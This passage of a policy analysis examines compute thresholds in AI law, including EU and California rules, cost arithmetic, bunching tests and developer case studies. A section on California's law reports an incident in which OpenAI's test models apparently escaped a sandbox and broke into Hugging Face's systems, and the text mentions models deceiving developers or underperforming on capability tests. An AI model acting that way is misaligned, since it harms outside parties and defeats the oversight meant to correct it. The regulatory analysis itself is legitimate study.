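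The EU has not changed its threshold so far. France and Germany pushed for a higher one in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A threshold that catches so many models selects poorly. It also reaches more developers for whom the duties are a serious expense, and they are the most likely to design their models to avoid it.

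### Revenue, spending and users as alternatives

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objects to compute as a basis for regulation because it is an expense companies already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. His essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts this with the size tests in American banking law. Those tests have problems too, but banks' desire to grow generally outweighs the incentive to stay small. Ball concludes that regulators must either keep raising the compute threshold, so that smaller companies soon develop models with the same abilities without scrutiny, or leave it in place until it covers much of the industry.

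Ball's premise also supports the view that thresholds have little effect on design. If companies already work hard to save compute, a threshold can add little to their effort, and they would have found most of the savings without it. His argument is better evidence that a threshold will become outdated than that it will change designs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Like compute, this spending is an expense, so the objection to compute also applies to it in principle. But to get below the threshold, a company would have to shrink or split up its whole research programme, which is much harder than trimming one training run. They concede that nobody has found a model-based trigger that tracks dangerous abilities better than compute. They also warn against using dangerous abilities as the trigger,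 because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, prefers thresholds based on revenue. A high revenue threshold would exempt those start-ups from regulation. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published by the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, whereas a small team may not be able to, even if its model was expensive to train. They also show that a threshold based on training cost would be unstable, using the example of a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 70B on reasoning examples from a larger DeepSeek model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, and that all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind the model cost close to $1 billion.

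California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only if that compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the cost test would have exempted runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and larger runs as chips became cheaper.

After that veto, California's governor commissioned a broader assessment. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend matching the measure to a law's purpose, such as using company size to protect start-ups or the number of users to find widely used models. They advise against using compute alone but accept it as an easy initial filter. They are also wary of general measures of company size, since a small firm like DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with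 AI.

| Test | When the developer knows the result | What it finds best | Likely way to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large general-purpose models | Better data, distillation, longer reasoning |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Expensive models | Building on another company's model |
| Yearly AI research spending | When setting the budget | Large AI developers | Moving research to a partner |
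| Revenue | After sales | Companies able to pay for compliance | Delaying sales, or using the model only internally |
| Number of users | After release | Risks from widespread use | Selling to a few large customers |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Dangerous abilities | Testing less, or making the model underperform |

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the alternatives either track a model's ability less well or come too late. Transformer argues that spending has the first fault, and that user numbers and demonstrated impact have both. The timing objection is strong when a law is meant to prevent harm before release. Appenzeller and Perault themselves say that a company earns revenue only after it has deployed a model and had some success in the market. Timing matters less for duties that begin after release, such as reporting incidents, for which a count of users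 would work.

The claim about ability has less evidence behind it. Transformer offers no measurements, and Heim and Koessler describe their ranking of metrics as a first pass. They rate compute's correlation with risk as "medium" and that of capability tests as "medium to high". They rate user numbers high for some risks and low for others. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before release, but they report that its link with ability has weakened. Heim's advice on what to count has also changed. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted to count only the first large training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. A year later he and his co-authors recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. If experts revise the count that quickly, a fixed legal definition will soon leave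 gaps that developers can use.

### The expected pattern of training runs

If thresholds only sort models, training runs should not cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Budgets, chip supply and expected sales should explain the size of a run. Two companies with similar finances and access to chips should train at about the same scale, even if only one faces the legal duties.

If thresholds only sort models, changes in the law should not affect the size of training runs either. There should be no surge in runs just above 10^26 operations in the year between the end of the federal reporting rule and the start of California's law, beyond what growing budgets would have produced anyway.

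An absence of bunching would support this view only if some developers could realistically have chosen either side of a threshold. Under almost any theory, a company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cross both thresholds, and a university training a model with 10^22 FLOP would cross neither. The useful evidence comes from companies that could afford a run slightly above a threshold and would have faced substantial duties for it.

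## The case that AI methods change first and the rules follow

A third position is that researchers find better ways to build models for scientific and commercial reasons, the new methods weaken the link between training compute and a model's abilities, and lawmakers then revise rules they wrote for the old methods. Ansari describes even the first thresholds as following from the methods of the time: "The regulatory architecture mirrored the computational architecture." In 2023, developers improved their models mostly through larger training runs, so lawmakers based the thresholds on training compute.

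This position holds only if methods changed without much pressure from the law and before lawmakers revised the rules.

### Hooker's warning

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, made an early version of the argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that thresholds depend on a stable relationship between training compute and risk, and that no such relationship exists. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, adds other ways to improve a model with little or no extra training compute, such as fine-tuning it on instructions or letting it use software tools.

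Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. This mainly shows that hardware improved. Graphics chips do more arithmetic per second, but a compute threshold counts total arithmetic, which may have changed much less.

In a more relevant comparison, between language models, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than twenty times as many parameters, according to Cohere. The gap in training compute was smaller because Meta trained its model on far more text, 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the better model used about a fifth of the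 compute.

Hooker's central claim has held up well. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after her essay and matched models that had used many times its compute. The policy paper has held up less well on the largest models. It suggested that more compute does not always bring more ability and objected that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, but the leading developers kept enlarging their training runs. In spring 2025 a European Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above 10^25 FLOP (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). By that October a few had passed 10^26, including models from OpenAI and xAI, according to outside estimates reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

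A fixed threshold therefore had two problems. More models crossed it as budgets grew, and better methods let other capable models stay below it.

### Ord on inference

A few months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences of using more compute after training, for inference, depend on where that inference takes place. If it happens mostly when customers use a model, the model's ability depends partly on how much each customer can spend on an answer, and a threshold for training compute loses much of its purpose. Stealing a model's parameters also becomes less useful, because the thief needs a lot of compute to run the model at full strength.

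Repeated attempts can improve a model's results without increasing its training compute. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and an automatic test can identify a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The user pays for ten times as much inference. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, and many tasks have no reliable test.

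Developers can also use inference internally to produce better training data. Ord found the effects of this harder to predict. It might make larger training runs worthwhile again, or a model might learn from its own long reasoning, reason better as a result, and repeat the process, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. It cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training compute, and expects inference's share to grow. It adds that training a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little compute. A regulator who counts all of that training may therefore see almost no change in the total, even though the model is much more capable.

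Since Ord wrote, developers have used inference both in deployment and in training, but lawmakers have responded mainly to its use in training. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold for training compute without mentioning reinforcement learning. California's 2025 law mentions it, and the European guidelines of July 2025 appear to count the compute used to generate the attempts a model learns from. Both came after o1 had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve a model, so in this case the rules changed after the method did.

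The count still excludes inference for customers, because nobody knows before release how many questions people will ask or how long the model will reason about each. Ord's expectation that inference would undermine training thresholds has come only partly true. Ansari reports that researchers increasingly want to keep the training thresholds as a first filter and add separate rules for inference.

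### Better models from smaller training runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. In September, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less of it than GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not publish the figures, so this is an outside estimate.

Epoch attributed the drop to the gains OpenAI could get from post-training. Until 2024, developers used very little of their training compute for post-training. Once they had learned to train models to reason, additional reinforcement learning improved a model more than using the same compute for a larger pre-training run. OpenAI could do this quickly with a fairly small model. A model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more chips, more practice tasks and more time, while competitors were already releasing reasoning models. Epoch predicted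 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon need a large amount itself.

The timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI chose a smaller training run for legal reasons. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule in January 2025, and California's law was not signed until September, after GPT-5's release. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP applied from August, but both models were probably above it. OpenAI therefore had little to gain legally from a smaller run, and it had a clear commercial reason to choose one.

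In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and he gave better algorithms much of the credit. Chinese developers had a further reason to economize because American export controls limited their supply of chips, but Anthropic was not subject to those controls.

The statement is important evidence, but it is hard to interpret because McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. A company that released four small models and two stronger ones far above the threshold could truthfully say that most of its models were under it. A model's compute total also depends on whether it includes the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, which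 is consistent with McCandlish's statement only if the largest models are exceptions or developers differ widely.

California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the compute threshold in California's definition, however capable it is, so Anthropic could release it without the report. The company probably did not keep its models small to avoid this rule, since it has also proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover such a model.

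### California's law and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Accounts differ on whether the reason was the amount of harm, the amount of training compute, or both.

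The evidence for the definition of harm is strong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives much the same explanation. The break-in led to no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests it caused damage near the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

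Those accounts omit one kind of reportable incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also lists cases where a frontier model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, even if no one is injured. The statute makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but whether the exception applies is debatable, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had not asked them to escape its own controls.

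The harm definition is enough to explain why OpenAI had no duty to report, but training compute could have been a second reason. The statute ties every kind of critical safety incident to a frontier model, so a developer doesn't have to report an incident caused by a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. None of these accounts gives the training compute of the models involved, so it is unclear whether the compute threshold also exempted OpenAI.

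California would have to both lower its compute threshold and broaden its definition of harm to be sure of covering incidents like the break-in. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the break-in reportable, because it did not meet the definition of harm. Broadening the definition alone would still miss incidents caused by capable models below 10^26.

The legislature acknowledged this weakness in SB 53's findings, which state, in the text published by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Governor Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold.

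In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes and specifically asked that incident reporting cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. Its proposals include the cap on AI research done by AIs, reporting of more kinds of incident, and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature has not yet voted on the proposals.

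In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. Neither set of laws contains a compute threshold, so the case can proceed however much compute was used to train the models. This supports the argument for technology-neutral rules, although the suit came months after the harm, which is the usual drawback of such rules.

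### Requests to raise and lower the threshold

Companies have asked regulators to move the threshold in opposite directions. In Europe, the industry paper in the German lobby register proposed 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25. In the United States, where the state laws use 10^26, Anthropic wants a federal threshold of 10^25.

Both proposals respond to real technical changes. Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, and better methods are a reason to lower it. The Commission's spokesperson mentioned both developments to Pinsent Masons and thought the threshold should change over time, but didn't say in which direction. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and California has a yearly review, so lawmakers in both places expected technology to make their thresholds outdated.

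*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the requirement fell about 25-fold between Biden's order in October 2023 and December 2026, so a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at the time of the order would need only about 4 × 10^24. The estimate is very uncertain. The paper's range runs from a halving every 14 months, which would give 1.6 × 10^25, to one every five months, which would give about 6 × 10^23. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 falls within this range. It is lower than the order's 10^26, but may let models become at least as capable before duties begin.

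David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes, he pointed out that 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, and argued that the rules would reach smaller and independent developers, who are less able to bear the cost. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, a run of that size costs about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford.

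If developers can reach worrying abilities with 10^25 FLOP of compute, the existence of far larger models does not make models trained with that much safe. The concern about cost does not depend on how dangerous these models are, and lawmakers could largely address it with a revenue test like California's.

### Testing ability directly

The American executive order of June 2026 instead uses a classified test of what a model can do. Such a test is useful if methods keep changing, because when a better algorithm makes a model more dangerous, the model's test result should change too, while its compute count may not. The Commission's spokesperson also wanted to supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators of ability.

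Keeping a test secret makes it harder to prepare for, since a developer cannot train a model to fail questions without knowing them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is fair or measures the right abilities. A secret test, like any capability test, also gives companies little warning before training, so a low compute threshold could still be used to choose which models to test, much as Heim and Koessler proposed.

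A capability test would also influence how developers build AI. A developer can escape duties under a compute threshold by using less compute. If the law instead tested for knowledge of biological weapons, the developer could remove dangerous biology from the training data or train the model to lack that knowledge. Regulators might welcome this, provided the ability is gone and not just hidden. Lawmakers who replace a compute threshold to keep up with the technology could therefore end up influencing it more directly.

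### Co-creation or capture

If rules follow methods, regulators depend on people who know the methods, most of whom work for AI companies. Supporters of their involvement can call it co-creation, while critics call it regulatory capture, meaning that the rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but it sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law therefore depends on practices the companies develop themselves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise, so they should design their own risk practices and publish the evidence for public bodies to check. This lets the government learn about the risks before it fixes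 detailed rules that may soon be out of date.

McCandlish's statement shows the value of that expertise, since outsiders could not otherwise have known how many of Anthropic's models fell below 10^26. Critics can reply that Anthropic chose what to disclose, and that it gave no per-model figures during a debate about its own proposal. Defenders can answer that the proposal would place more of Anthropic's own models under the rules. But a rule that burdens the company proposing it can still help that company if it burdens competitors more.

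OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had already spent heavily on its own safeguards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the safeguards.

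The request can be right even if it serves OpenAI's interests. OpenAI had just learned that its controls were inadequate, and a competitor with weaker controls could cause the same harm. Still, a legislature should ask whether a cheaper safeguard would work as well, and should not rely on OpenAI alone for the answer.

People also move between AI companies, research institutes and government. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not evidence that anyone changed their advice. Such moves bring technical knowledge into government, but they can make officials and advisers reluctant to offend a possible employer.

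Outside auditors face a more direct conflict of interest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The governor's panel recommended licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them. According to Random Length News, the panel also wants the state to set baseline standards that companies must follow, which would give them less control than SB 53 does.

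The evidence suggests that companies both give regulators facts they need and promote rules that suit their own position. The compute threshold is a good case for telling these apart, because a regulator could require developers to report each model's training compute and test results in confidence, including for models below the threshold. It could then judge Anthropic's case for 10^25 by comparing the figures for each Claude model with those for competitors' models.

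## Whether developers hold training runs under the legal lines

The three views disagree first about whether any developer trains a smaller model than it wanted in order to stay under a legal threshold. Arithmetic can show which developers would gain by doing so, and the record of past training runs may show whether any have.

### What a smaller run costs

A developer that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties by stopping just under 10^25. A scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough idea of how much quality the model would lose. It divides a model's error in predicting text into a part that no amount of training removes and a reducible part. If the developer balances parameters and data well, the reducible part is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is training compute. Halving the compute therefore raises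 the reducible part by about 11 percent, and a tenfold cut raises it by about 42 percent.

The smaller run is also cheaper. An H100 chip at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. That is twice Heim and Koessler's price. The developer saves $14 million by halving its run, but it presumably expected the larger model's extra quality to be worth more than that. Staying under the threshold therefore costs it the value of that extra quality minus the $14 million saved.

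Estimating the difference takes an assumption about what quality is worth. Suppose a model's value rises in proportion to the fall in its reducible error, and the developer picked the size at which one more dollar of compute would bring in exactly one more dollar of value. If the preferred run costs P and the developer cuts it by a factor of r, then

net loss = P × [(r^0.154 − 1) / 0.154 − (1 − 1/r)]

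The first term in the brackets is the value lost and the second is the compute saved. For the run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, P is $28 million. The developer would lose about $20.5 million in value and save $14 million by keeping the run under the legal line, for a net loss of $6.5 million. It gains from doing so only if the legal duties would cost it more than $6.5 million.

| Preferred run (FLOP) | Rise in reducible error if cut to 10^25 | Compute saved | Duties must cost more than this to justify the cut |
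|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 3% | $2.8 million | $0.3 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 11% | $14 million | $6.5 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 28% | $56 million | $72 million |
| 10^26 | 42% | $126 million | $260 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 82% | $686 million | $3.1 billion |

These figures are probably too low for the leading companies, because a model that drops from first place to third may lose most of its customers. They are probably too high for developers that can make up the lost quality with better data or distillation.

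The figures are also proportional to the price of compute, which varies widely. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by further training existing ones, gives about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips for 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 1.9 million chip-hours and costs less than $10 million even at $5 an hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model trained mainly on older A100 chips, gives 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would cost about €88 million at that rate. When compute gets cheaper but complying with the duties does not, the duties matter more to the decision, so a fixed threshold could have more influence over time on developers near it.

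The cost of the duties depends on what a company already has in place. The $0.3 million at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would pay for one or two specialists for a year, and evaluating, securing and reporting on a model surely costs more than that, so a developer could save money by trimming the run to below the threshold. The $6.5 million at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would pay for about 25 specialists at $250,000 each. A small company that had to build its testing and security from nothing might spend that much, but a company with another model above the threshold already has most of what it needs. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP and beyond, it is hard to see how the duties could cost enough to make trimming worthwhile.

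Developers of open models have another reason to stay under the threshold. The Commission's guidelines exempt models released under free licences from some ordinary duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, according to the trade news site PPC Land. An open model that crosses 10^25 FLOP therefore loses its exemption and also takes on the heavier duties.

A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million at the same price per FLOP, ten times as much as a run at the European threshold. A compliance cost of $1 million could persuade a developer in Europe to stay under the threshold if it wanted up to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but in the United States only if it wanted less than about 1.1 × 10^26. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a $140 million run would account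 for about 31 hours of its spending. Having to publish a transparency report won't persuade a company of that size to give up a model it wants.

The EU's ordinary duties begin at 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that receives much less attention. By the same arithmetic, a developer that wanted to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP would give up only about $65,000 worth of compute by halving its run. The paperwork could cost a small team that much, so the incentive to stay under the threshold may be strongest for developers of models that no one considers dangerous.

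### How a bunching test works

Economists look for this behaviour by counting cases on both sides of a threshold, such as incomes near a tax limit or car weights near a limit in fuel-economy rules. For AI, a researcher would sort training runs into narrow bands of compute, fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many runs should lie near the threshold. If developers stop short, the band just below the threshold holds more runs than predicted and the bands just above hold fewer, because the extra runs would otherwise have been slightly larger.

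The width of the gap above the threshold can be used to estimate what the duties cost. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) sets out the standard model, in which people bunch at a notch if their preferred choice lies only a little beyond it. The last person to bunch is indifferent between staying and crossing. In the example above, the indifferent developer's net loss from staying under the threshold equals its compliance cost. If the duties cost every developer $6.5 million, runs between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP should disappear. If they cost $1 million, the gap should end near 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

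The same paper notes that bunching is typically diffuse, with no hole above the notch, and that errors and frictions can explain this. AI developers face many of both. They extend runs that go well, add more reinforcement learning than they planned, or leave a margin because they aren't sure how the regulator will count compute. A cautious developer might stop at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a search for runs just under 10^25 would miss that run.

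### What the counts of models show

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It gave compute figures for 25 of them, and nine of those were between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Six were at 1.2 × 10^25 or less: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Zhipu's GLM-4, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. The range just above 10^25 is therefore well populated, though it would be nearly empty if the legal threshold there strongly deterred developers.

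That is evidence against a large effect in this period, but the period is early. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, a month after Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, and companies had planned several of the other models before they could have known it. The duties began only in August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A fair test needs training runs that developers planned from about 2025 onwards.

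The list also cannot show a surplus of models below the threshold, because Epoch searched for models above it. Epoch names 22 more models that it thinks fell short, though it cannot rule out that they crossed the threshold. Some known models are just below it, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which Epoch puts at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta's video generator Movie Gen, for which Epoch notes that Meta reported slightly under 10^25. Meta was probably not avoiding the threshold, since it had released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier.

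Epoch AI's list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range that extends well below the threshold. Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule, so xAI must have planned it while the rule was in force. Grok-3 exceeded the reporting threshold by a wide margin, as did Grok 4, which Epoch estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and describes as the largest known training run. Based on the arithmetic, a notch should not change the plans of such developers. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 can't be used in a bunching test without figures for each model.

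Another possible test is to compare the number of models above a threshold with forecasts based on earlier trends, since widespread avoidance would make the number lower than forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. But its conservative and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80, so avoidance could halve the expected number and the total would still fall within the projected range. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a similarly wide range for the EU threshold, projecting 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

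### Why outside estimates could hide bunching

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from what they do reveal. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For several others, it compared the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each out in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.

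An error of that size matters little for a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. In Epoch's test, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, almost twice the true figure, which put the model above the EU threshold when it was actually below. Two published figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 differ even more. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas Epoch's later figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25.

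Suppose a hundred developers each stopped a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU duties. If Epoch estimated the compute of every run from benchmarks, and its errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 46 of the runs would appear to be above 10^25. Only about nine would appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, where a researcher would look for the cluster. The rest would be spread out below 8 × 10^24, and the estimates would look like an ordinary range of model sizes.

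The small number of runs makes this worse. If the smooth curve predicts three runs in a band, five or more will fall there by chance almost one time in five. Epoch's data also omit many models. Epoch could estimate training compute for 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023, and it covers small models less completely than large ones.

Even accurate outside estimates may leave out compute that the law counts. The usual formula covers the first large training run, while the EU total also includes compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data. A developer that stopped at a legal total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could appear in a public database at 7 × 10^24. The absence of visible bunching just below the thresholds is therefore weak evidence about mid-sized developers. It is stronger evidence about the largest ones, whose runs exceed the thresholds by more than the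 likely error.

### Developers near the threshold

With statistics this weak, individual cases carry more weight, especially where a developer explains how it chose a model's size.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most striking case. DeepSeek says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is at least 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6 percent below the EU threshold. A company trying to use as much compute as it could while staying under the threshold might end up with a figure like this.

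But the figure leaves out the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate expert models with reinforcement learning and distilled them into one. Those stages could easily add another 6 percent to the compute, as could 2 trillion more training tokens, which the phrase "more than 32T" does not rule out. The model may therefore be above the threshold by the EU's count. Its compute is almost three times that of DeepSeek-V3, a normal increase for a successor, and export controls limit DeepSeek's supply of chips regardless of the AI Act. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes the mixture-of-experts design as a continuation of earlier DeepSeek models and explains its changes as ways to make training stable and efficient. DeepSeek also discloses the number that matters most for the estimate, 49 billion active parameters, and repeats it in the model card.

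The Swiss model Apertus is a better test of whether European law matters, because its developers set out to comply with it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of the 10^25 threshold. The team had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended the run to 15 trillion, which increased the compute by two thirds. This was possible because the training schedule did not require a fixed end date. At the same compute per token, the team could have added another 7 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. The report attributes the training recipe to experiments on small models and to the project's tight timetable, which kept the team from testing some settings at scale.

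Other legal rules influenced Apertus. The developers removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before the opt-out. They deleted personal information and changed the training objective to reduce word-for-word memorisation, which they linked to copyright and privacy risks. They also considered a mixture-of-experts design but rejected it as not yet proven enough. Given their attention to the law, they would probably have mentioned the compute threshold if it had determined the model's size.

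Its successor is closer to the threshold. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million chip-hours of further training for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 6 million for the original. If the chips worked equally efficiently, the cumulative total is about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding post-training and some phases missing from the logged total. The next round of training could carry Apertus over 10^25, and it would then lose its exemption as an open model. But a public project with a fixed allocation on a national supercomputer might stop below that line for lack of chips, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether it stopped for that reason or to keep the exemption.

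Mistral, the leading French developer, seems to have moved further above the threshold. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Mistral Large 2, released that July, took 2.1 × 10^25. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act by July, so a company trying to stay below the threshold had reason to use less compute for the second model. Both estimates are imprecise. Epoch derived the first from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and a figure 10 percent lower would fall below the threshold.

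Smaller developers mention the threshold only to classify models they have already built. *EngGPT2* describes its total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP as "well below" 10^25, which is 175 times larger. Its developers also accept that the model is general-purpose, although they might have argued otherwise because it falls short of the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's guidelines. A company designing models to escape the lighter duties on general-purpose models would make that argument.

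*Thomson* likewise concludes that its models, at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP or less, do not trigger the systemic-risk rules. The EU's one-third rule for modified models is more relevant to its developers. The larger Thomson model would exceed a third of the original model's compute if the original had taken less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed limit applies to modified systemic-risk models whose original compute is unknown, and the larger Thomson model used only about a seventh of that. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. If that was right, no developer had yet had a reason to keep a modification under the systemic-risk limit.

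### Withholding models, changing dates and saying less

A developer can also respond to a threshold by keeping a model out of the EU instead of changing it. Under the guidelines, a developer that explicitly excludes the EU market avoids responsibility when another company builds the model into a product there, PPC Land reports. Kumar and Manning note that compute rules may discourage developers from releasing models the rules cover.

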